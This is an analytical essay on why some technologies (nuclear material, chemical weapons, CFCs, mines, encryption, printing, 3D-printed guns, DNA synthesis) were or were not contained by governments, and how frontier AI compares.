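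The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Each government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check its accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. They cannot stop a government from taking material for a bomb, but they aim to notice any diversion early enough for other countries to respond. In one year they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They are weakest at finding sites that a government does not declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but governments may decline to adopt it.

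Supplier controls make a secret programme slower and easier to spot. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their licensing rules. New enrichment methods made these controls harder to maintain. When GE Hitachi planned a commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, regulators had to consider whether its success would lead other countries to copy it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* notes that this risk was very hard to evaluate. Consumers stood to gain little, since enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 percent of the cost of electricity.

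R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former US State Department adviser, thinks that technology controls have already lost most of their effect on states. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly any country could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or restricted parts. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The bomb was as hard to make as before, but ordinary industry had improved. Yet most of the countries he studied, including Italy and Sweden, did not build nuclear weapons. He attributed this in MIT News' *3 Questions* to their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without the bomb.

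A security guarantee reduces a country's need for its own nuclear weapons and gives the protector leverage over it. In the 1970s the United States warned South Korea that a nuclear weapons programme would endanger their alliance, and South Korea gave it up. Washington forced Taiwan to do the same in 1988. Such promises work only while people believe them. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia broke in 2014. According to SIPRI, several European governments, including Germany's, now want nuclear protection from France and Britain as well as the United States.

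States use coercion as a last resort, and in Iran it has disrupted inspection. A 2015 agreement limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67 percent, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and most of the enrichment work is already done at 60 percent. IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily when Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that month. Iran then shut the inspectors out. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

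In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A joint statement by the UK, France, Germany and the United States, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), complained that Iran had not even disclosed the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant. In November the agency still could not say where the uranium was. Its director, Rafael Grossi, had said in April that his teams sealed the material on their last visit but needed to check it, according to UN News (2026).

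The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and that it accuses its enemies of using inspectors' findings as legal cover for strikes on its nuclear plants. The strikes damaged the plants but also ended inspections, the best source of information about the uranium already produced there. Inspections depend on a government's consent, and a government has less reason to consent if it expects its disclosures to help an enemy choose targets.

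### The A. Q. Khan network

Supply controls failed most seriously against the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge plans back to Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) considers his knowledge of which companies sold the parts more important than the plans. Khan used these contacts to equip Pakistan's programme and then to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya.

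A. Q. Khan's network mostly supplied Iran and North Korea with second-hand centrifuges and selected technologies. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts. The network used a factory in Malaysia to machine components, and also supplied Libya with uranium gas and a bomb design. Dealers bought many items separately, described them as civilian goods and shipped them through countries with weak controls. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003 the authorities seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the *BBC China*. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December, and the network collapsed soon afterwards.

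The nuclear analyst David Albright calls the Khan affair a massive failure of export controls, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. But Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, concludes that it slowed proliferation overall. Khan took a design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and came without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Pakistan needed about six years to develop its centrifuge, by Kemp's estimate, while countries that designed simpler centrifuges themselves took an average of two. Because Khan's customers all needed the same unusual parts, intelligence agencies learned which orders to look for. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring it forward.

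Montgomery's argument is convincing for Libya, which never got its plant running. It is weaker for Iran, whose enrichment industry began with Khan's machines and eventually produced the uranium that inspectors can no longer find. Khan's help delayed Iran only if Iran would otherwise have built a simpler centrifuge sooner, which is possible but hard to establish. Export controls did not keep the technology from determined buyers, but they forced those buyers to rely on smugglers whom spies could watch.

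### Are nuclear weapons an exception to the spread of technology?

Suleyman holds that every foundational technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and widespread, and that nuclear weapons are at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". Kemp's history supports Suleyman's view better than the accidents and remaining warheads Suleyman cites, because the ability to enrich uranium spread, much as Suleyman would expect, while few countries chose to build a bomb.

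This makes nuclear restraint less secure than it looks, since a government can lose faith in an ally much faster than it can build an industry. SIPRI also reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and that in May the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the 1980s, but SIPRI expects it to start growing again.

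Suleyman's qualification matters less for private groups. Kemp's conclusion is about states, which can run an enrichment plant for years on their own territory. A terrorist group would probably have to steal or buy its fissile material, and none is known to have obtained enough for a bomb. Selden, looking back on the Livermore experiment, thought a group with great technical skill and ample resources could build one.

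### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. It covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including newly invented ones. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Armies gave up less military power than one might expect from the size of these stocks, because masks and protective suits make gas much less effective against trained troops.

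Gas attacks still kill civilians. In August 2013, the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the following summer, none of the declared stock remained in the country. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018. The use of sarin in 2017 suggests that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Better inspections could not eliminate the risk of chlorine attacks, because water companies everywhere use the chemical.

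In 2014, Kemp offered the taboo against chemical weapons as a model for a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons, claiming that the few dictators who built chemical weapons became outcasts and lost power. But the United States and the Soviet Union built the largest stockpiles, and Assad stayed in office for eleven years after the chemical attack on Ghouta. The taboo has made chemical weapons rare, but a government fighting for survival may ignore it.

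### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for cutting production, and later amendments turned the cuts into a ban. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's output. DuPont was also well placed to sell substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries extra time and a fund to help pay for the change. Every UN member state eventually joined, and governments have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

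Scientists can catch cheating by sampling the air, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Many of the substitutes for banned compounds are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well.

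The Montreal Protocol let people keep their refrigerators but changed the refrigerants inside them. A good substitute removes most of the temptation to cheat. More broadly, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the technologies usually cited as precedents for stopping one often offered modest short-term benefits.

### Anti-personnel mines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans mines designed to explode when a person steps on or near them. Aid organisations and a group of medium-sized countries led the negotiations, without the major military powers. More than 160 countries have joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate and relies mainly on annual reports and public shaming. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, and many armed groups make their own mines from fertiliser and scrap.

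Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared invasion more than the shame of leaving. They gave notice in 2025, after Russia had attacked Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a vast scale, and all had left by February 2026. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

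The five countries acted lawfully, since the treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice. They could also restore the capability quickly, because mines are cheap and any arms manufacturer can make them. When a country gives up a simple weapon, little besides its promise stops it from acquiring the weapon again.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the country then returned to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered gunsmiths in one town, required official permission for each order and gradually bought fewer guns. Perrin thought these controls worked because the large warrior class despised a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman, and because an island country faced little danger of invasion. Japanese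 gun technology hardly advanced until American warships arrived in 1853.

Historians of Japan have objected that nobody gave up the gun. Regional lords kept matchlocks in their armouries and trained men to use them. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell showed that farmers also owned many guns to protect crops from wild boar and deer. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had two centuries of peace, so rulers had little reason to buy better weapons. On this account, the shoguns licensed guns and lost interest in improving them, which is far less than abolishing them. Their success also depended on peace at home and on foreign powers staying away.

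### How biased is the usual list of cases?

Perrin's story still appears in lists of technologies that governments held back. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, includes a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. He mainly argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget cancelled projects. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have had 670,000 times the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. A longer list by Maas had about 160 candidates, many of which he thought needed much more investigation.

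A long list of abandoned technologies does not show that restraint is common. Governments dropped nuclear aircraft partly because of their cost, and Teller's bomb had no sensible military use. Maas replies that people are too quick to explain every cancellation by cost or lack of use, and that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion did decide a few cases. His evidence supports this modest claim.

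The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because it would harm others. A country that gives up nuclear weapons to keep an ally would not qualify. The group had investigated three cases when it last updated *Incentivized technologies not pursued* in 2023. Its list of plausible cases it had not yet examined included CFCs, chemical weapons and land mines.

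In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts examines three cases, which are cooling the planet artificially, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. All three involve large sums. Cooling the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. AI Impacts concludes that social norms can be very effective at holding back a technology when regulators enforce them, partly because people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but seldom one who blocks something useful. It acknowledges, however, that it is unclear whether any company or government was strongly tempted to pursue these technologies, since much of the benefit would have gone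 to the public at large.

The usual list therefore misses some cases of restraint, because cancelled projects are forgotten, and includes some false ones, because states violate bans in secret. The Soviet Union, for example, kept a biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against it. The list also depends on when it is drawn up. In 2024 it would have counted Finland and Poland among the successes of the mine ban, which both have since decided to leave.

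Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to a fair sample, because historians can count the countries that stopped as well as those that finished. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that governments started or seriously considered. Ten countries built weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so about seven in ten stopped short. That is a better record than Kennedy expected. But the governments that stopped could give up the bomb and keep their reactors, and many had a nuclear-armed ally. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that states would hold back a technology whose dangerous and profitable forms are hard to separate.

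## Which technologies escaped state control, and why?

The American government spent about 25 years trying to limit who could use strong encryption, and largely gave up in 2000. The same cipher can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer or hide a top-secret message, as Diffie and Landau observe in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. The printing press and 3D-printed guns are other common examples of technologies that escaped control. A government may fail to control a technology because it lacks the capacity or the will to enforce its rules, because its own law stops it, or because it decides that the technology's benefits are worth more than control.

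### How the NSA lost control of research

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and receiver needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it in advance. In public-key cryptography each person has two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them and a private one that is needed to decrypt it. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* quotes a comparison with a letter box, where anyone can drop in a message but only the owner can take it out. Whitfield Diffie had the idea in 1975 and published it with Martin Hellman of Stanford University in 1976. Three MIT researchers found a practical method in 1977. Strangers could now communicate privately without a courier, and internet commerce later depended on public-key cryptography.

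The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had until then kept most advanced cryptography to itself. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes its response. An NSA employee warned the engineers' professional association that a Stanford conference talk might break export law, but the speakers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The agency imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, which the government later lifted. It also offered to take over all public funding of unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it screen every proposal, but the White House decided that the National Science Foundation should also keep funding such work.

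The NSA wanted the same power over cryptography research that the government claims over nuclear weapons designs, which are legally secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. A committee set up at its request recommended only that researchers voluntarily submit papers to the agency before publication. Under that arrangement, which began in 1980, the NSA asked for few changes. Secrecy failed because the agency had little legal authority over private researchers and could not persuade others to give it more.

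### Why export controls worked for so long

The government had more success in limiting the use of cryptography. It classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice. No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Because maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, companies often sold the weaker, exportable one at home as well. The government could therefore limit the encryption available to Americans by controlling what large software firms exported.

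In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of encryption products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A personal computer could search all 2⁴⁰ values, about 1.1 trillion, in roughly a month. Searching the 56-bit keys of the American civilian standard took 65,536 times as much work. Even weak encryption was a nuisance to the NSA if enough people used it, because the agency had to decide in a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording.

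Diffie and Landau opposed government controls on cryptography, but they judge that the controls prevented its widespread use for forty of the fifty years they were in force. The basic theory of public-key cryptography was in print for roughly the last fourteen of those forty years. A government may therefore still be able to delay the use of a technology after it has lost control of the underlying knowledge.

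### PGP and the limits of a chokepoint

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people encrypt email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. According to Johnson's *The Crypto Wars*, an announcement appeared on an activists' network on 5 June and within hours on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Copies soon reached other countries. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors closed it in 1996 without giving a reason.

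By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, note that the typeface was easy for computers to scan and that the government did not challenge the book. The company that later owned PGP arranged in 1998 for a Swiss firm to build the program from a printed book, which could legally leave the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

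Licensing exports works if an identifiable company ships a finished product. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had no foreign sales to lose, and the state lacked the capacity to contain the program because neither he nor the government could recall the copies. But PGP was so hard to use that it remained a tool for specialists. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told the historians Jarvis and Martin for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the agency would gladly have let small developers write encryption if no company earning over $10 million a year did so. The agency expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit.

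### The Clipper chip

The NSA was more worried about large companies, and in 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper, which offered stronger encryption than the civilian standard but gave the government a way to decrypt communications. Under this arrangement, called *key escrow*, two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key, and police with a court order could obtain both parts.

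The administration made Clipper voluntary and hoped that government purchases would create a market for it. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994, but few people bought the chips. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, obtained FBI documents, described in its *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, which show that the bureau thought such encryption would have to be compulsory. In 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked the Senate for a law requiring it. Vice President Al Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and not the administration's policy.

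The White House instead offered incentives. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", a version of escrow in which private firms could hold the spare keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on it, though some may have joined only to get export licences. The plan depended on other governments adopting similar systems, but in 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it.

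Jarvis and Martin asked eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups why key escrow failed. Most gave the greatest weight to the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products if Washington could get the keys. The sample is small, and the interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Baker said that nobody had examined the industry's claim very closely, and an NSA colleague gave more credit to the courts and to public anger about privacy. Still, the co-chair of the White House committee on encryption was among those who blamed the industry's warning. On that account, the government could have insisted on key escrow for longer, but the expected cost to American business made it less willing to do so.

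### Bernstein and the law of code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish the source code, a paper about it or a set of instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

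The majority reasoned that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can also run a machine, but the judges answered that a practical function does not cancel First Amendment protection for expression. The export rules therefore required scientists to get permission before they spoke. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, could delay indefinitely by referring the application to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The majority held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

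The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerned source code and left open the status of object code, the translated version that a computer runs. That gap matters to today's argument over whether AI model weights are speech. The court also accepted that the government might be allowed to block a publication that would immediately endanger the country. It might have upheld a licensing law with precise criteria, firm deadlines and review by a judge.

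The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government then loosened the export rules. In April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it, and the suit ended in 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Another appeals court held in 2000, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules. The lawsuits made the controls risky to defend, but no final ruling overturned them. Diffie and Landau think officials feared a loss in the Supreme Court, but the White House co-chair told Jarvis and Martin that the cases never came up in briefings on key escrow.

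### What governments kept after 2000

By 1999 foreign competition had weakened US export controls on encryption. A George Washington University survey found more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. In the House of Representatives, 257 of the 435 members sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In September the White House announced that it would loosen them. In Diffie and Landau's view, this let it keep discretion that a new law would have taken away. From January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length.

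The government had also come to value encryption more. In a study requested by Congress, the National Research Council had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of the sixteen panel members had security clearances, so they could weigh secret evidence about the harm. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and they needed that software to be secure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one senator called for new controls, but the Bush administration did not support him and he dropped the idea.

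The US government kept some control. The new rules still restricted selling foreign governments custom equipment for protecting national communications networks, the main targets of American eavesdropping, and required companies to submit many products for a technical review before export. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to design their networks so that police could tap them, though the companies did not have to decrypt what their customers had encrypted themselves.

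Investigators can also read a message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. In a case that came to court in 2001, the FBI had secretly recorded a suspect's keystrokes to get his PGP passphrase. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described PRISM, a programme that collected users' data from large American internet companies, and BULLRUN, which secretly weakened commercial encryption products and standards. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested in secret access because it had lost the public argument. One leaked document dates the effort to around 2000, which fits that explanation. People gained strong encryption, but less privacy from the state than the campaigners had hoped. Baker still thinks the NSA was right to warn that criminals and terrorists would benefit.

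### Printing and the Ottoman ban

Suleyman uses the printing press as his first example of how technologies spread. Europe had one press in the 1440s, Johannes Gutenberg's in Mainz, and about 1,000 fifty years later. Medieval France and Italy had each produced a few hundred thousand manuscripts a century, and within another hundred years each was producing around 400,000 books a year. European countries printed some 500 million books in the seventeenth century.

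European rulers tried to control the press. In January 1535 Francis I of France banned all printing after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he suspended the ban within weeks. Most rulers preferred licensing and censorship to a ban, partly because they used printers to publish their own laws and propaganda. European states lacked the capacity to stop forbidden books, because censors could punish a printer in their own city but an author could send a manuscript to a publisher across the border.

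The evidence that the Ottoman Empire banned printing is doubtful, though Bhaskar and Suleyman cite its attempt to restrict printing in Arabic as a case of failed containment. Many histories report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by the historian Kathryn Schwartz, traces this story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and historians made standard in the twentieth. In a passage reprinted in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, she concludes that the surviving sources do not support the claim. In her view, Europeans wanted to explain why the Ottomans had fallen behind, and a ban was a convenient explanation.

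Schwartz's argument does not rule out that a sultan issued such an order, since documents get lost. But Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by about 1493, so there was no general ban on printing presses. In *Printing banned by Islam?*, Pearse (2009) relays the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that a narrower rule may have barred non-Muslims from printing in the language of the Muslim rulers. Pearse also quotes an early European report that the Turks would not print their holy books because they thought printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures, which is a religious objection rather than a law.

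In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III gave permission for a press that would print in Turkish. His decree listed ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. But the press's founder, Ibrahim Müteferrika, published only seventeen titles before his death in the 1740s, and printing in Turkish and Arabic began to grow quickly only in the nineteenth century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing would probably have grown quickly once the sultan approved it. Possible explanations for the delay include a shortage of readers, the skill of the scribes and the cost of Arabic type, though historians disagree about their importance.

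If Schwartz is right, the Ottoman case is not an example of failed containment, because the state was not trying to contain the press. The case also fits poorly with Suleyman's claim that technologies spread by default. Muslims in Istanbul lived alongside printers for more than two centuries and mostly kept copying books by hand. A technology may spread slowly because people do not want it, and observers can easily credit or blame the government instead.

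### Home-made and 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, published files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department ordered the group to take the files down under the arms export rules it had once applied to Bernstein. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Since 2021 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post ready-to-print files for a gun's main part on the open internet, but copies remain easy to find.

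Making a printed gun takes a design file, a printer that costs a few hundred dollars, plastic and usually some metal parts. American federal law treats one component, the frame or receiver that holds the firing mechanism, as the gun, so someone who prints that part can generally buy the barrel and other parts without a background check. European countries usually control barrels too, but in 2020 designers released a design for a gun that needs no regulated parts. Anyone who makes one still needs ammunition, which many countries restrict. People can also make guns without a printer. Japan has very strict gun laws, but in 2022 a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe there with a gun he had built from metal pipes.

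The gun-control group Everytown reports that police in 20 American cities are recovering more printed guns, even as total recoveries of crime guns have fallen. The number rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024, according to WUFT (2025). Printed guns are still a small share of the crime guns that police recover. Smoking Gun's *Glock named top maker of crime guns recovered in US cities* reports that four ordinary manufacturers made 55 percent of those recovered in 2024. An American criminal who can easily get a factory-made pistol has little reason to print one.

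Printed guns appear to matter more where other guns are scarce. In one week in October 2025, Australian authorities seized more than 1,000 firearms and parts, 281 of them 3D-printed, and made 184 arrests, according to Michael West Media's *'Lethal weapons'* (2025). These figures partly reflect where police chose to search. In Britain, police seized 17 printed guns in one year, up from three in 2021, and the head of the National Crime Agency asked ministers to outlaw possession of the blueprints, according to RNA News' *NCA calls for possession of 3D-printed gun blueprints to be made illegal*. New South Wales, in Australia, had outlawed possession in 2015. Police Scotland (2025) recorded two printed guns in 2023 and none in the other years since 2020. Neither Britain nor Australia can remove the files from the internet, but both have so far kept the number of printed guns low.

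The United States has made less effort. Federal law generally lets anyone who may own a gun make one for personal use without a licence or a serial number, and the constitutional right to bear arms limits how far legislators can go. Regulators did act against kits for assembling guns at home, which were an easier target than design files. Everytown found that the number of guns from the largest kit maker, Polymer80, among crime guns recovered in 17 cities rose from none in 2017 to 757 in 2021. In 2022 the federal government extended serial numbers and background checks to many kits. Several cities sued Polymer80, which closed in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in 2025.

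### Why the reason for failure matters

Suleyman claims that technologies spread whatever governments do. To support this, he needs cases in which a government tried hard to stop a technology and could not. PGP and the Liberator files are two such cases, because once copies were online, no additional police or money would have recovered them. But both are small files that anyone can copy and use on an ordinary computer or a cheap 3D printer, so they provide little evidence about technologies that need a scarce material or a large factory.

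A technology's spread is weaker evidence that states cannot control it when they have chosen not to try. America's permissive rules on home-made guns do not show that it would be unable to enforce stricter ones. Countries that do try to enforce strict rules provide a better test. Past reluctance also does not predict what a government will do after a disaster. Britain banned almost all handguns within two years of the 1996 school shooting at Dunblane.

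If a government's own law is the obstacle, the outcome will vary between countries. A state without a First Amendment could have jailed Bernstein for publishing his program. The American government could also have written a licensing rule that met the judges' objections. The case therefore shows that officials in a free society must accept limits on their discretion if they want to control a technology through licensing.

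Cases where a state gave up control because it decided the benefits outweighed the dangers provide the least evidence about whether control is possible. In its study of encryption, the National Research Council weighed lost intelligence and harder police work against safer banking, commerce and communication. It might have reached the opposite conclusion about a technology that could kill millions of people, even if that technology was just as useful to business. Anyone who cites the end of encryption controls as a precedent for another technology has to show that the two have comparable benefits and dangers.

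In practice these reasons affect one another. American officials found the economic case for liberalisation more persuasive because the state had lost some of its capacity to contain encryption. Foreign companies already sold strong encryption, so the controls protected less intelligence at the same cost to American business. In the 1970s, when American firms dominated the computer market and few private customers wanted encryption, the same controls had cost little and achieved a great deal.

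## What makes a technology containable, and where does AI fall?

American controls on encryption worked while a few companies sold most of the world's computers, but failed once anyone could send a strong cipher abroad as a file. Controls on uranium have lasted longer, partly because enrichment requires a physical plant, which can't be sent electronically. Such physical and economic differences affect how much a government can achieve with a given amount of money, staff and determination.

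### Features that help or hinder control

A technology that needs a scarce input is easier to contain because the government can track that input. Every nuclear bomb, for example, needs fissile material. It also helps if there are few suppliers, because officials then have fewer firms to license or persuade. This is one reason CFCs disappeared so quickly once DuPont agreed to stop making them. Visible facilities help inspectors find undeclared activity. A satellite can detect the heat from a large reactor, but an encryption program leaves no sign outside the computer that runs it.

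Whether a government can recover from a mistake depends on how easily the technology can be copied. If smugglers obtain ten centrifuges, the authorities have ten to find, but there was no limit to the number of copies of the encryption program PGP once people had posted it on Usenet.

Some technologies also require skills that people cannot learn from documents. Even with Khan's stolen plans, Pakistan took years to get its centrifuge working. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 it infected nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

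The more civilian uses a technology has, the more controls disrupt people's lives and the more people will object to them. A ban on private uranium enrichment plants inconveniences almost nobody, while a ban on encryption would stop internet banking. Finally, rules become obsolete when a technology improves quickly. American officials had to loosen their limit on the length of exportable encryption keys within five years of setting it.

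Someone who wants a technology needs only one way to get it, so strictly controlling a scarce input achieves little if a finished copy is free to download.

Bhaskar and Suleyman think four features make AI and synthetic biology especially hard to contain. Both technologies have very general uses, evolve rapidly, are increasingly autonomous, and have asymmetric effects, meaning that one person or a small group can do disproportionate damage. In their view, falling costs strengthen all four features.

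General use and rapid evolution, which match the last two features discussed above, mainly affect how a technology spreads, while asymmetric effect and autonomy mainly affect the harm it can do. Asymmetry makes a failure of containment more harmful, but it does not make a technology hard to contain. A hydrogen bomb is as asymmetric as any weapon, yet no private group has one. Autonomy does affect spread in one way, because an AI model that can plan an experiment and correct its own mistakes supplies skills that its user lacks.

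| Feature | Fissile material | DNA synthesis | Encryption software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Yes | Few | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Few suppliers | Yes, mostly states | A few large firms and many small ones | No | Few chip makers; more firms publish models |
| Visible facilities | Reactors, yes; centrifuge plants, less so | No | No | Large training centres, yes; copies in use, often not |
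| Cost of copying | High | Low and falling | Almost nothing | Almost nothing once training ends |
| Skills beyond documents | Considerable | Considerable for making a virus | Few for users | Considerable for training, few for use |
| Civilian uses | Few | Many | Very many | Very many |
| Speed of improvement | Slow | Fast | Moderate | Very fast |
| Asymmetric effect | Extreme | Potentially extreme | Limited | Growing, with disputed limits |
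| Autonomy | None | None, though a virus spreads by itself | None | High and rising |

Frontier AI resembles fissile material in how containable it is while a company is training a model, but it resembles encryption software once the model is trained. DNA synthesis falls between the two, because a fairly small number of companies handle most orders but the product has thousands of harmless uses.

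### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company and receives the DNA by post. In 2018 a Canadian team reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had ordered for about $100,000. Someone who could not steal a dangerous virus or find it in nature would have to do something similar, so the companies that sell DNA are a chokepoint.

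Gene synthesis companies screen orders with software that compares them with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The companies also check that each customer is a genuine laboratory with a plausible reason for the order. Several large firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to do both checks. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the market.

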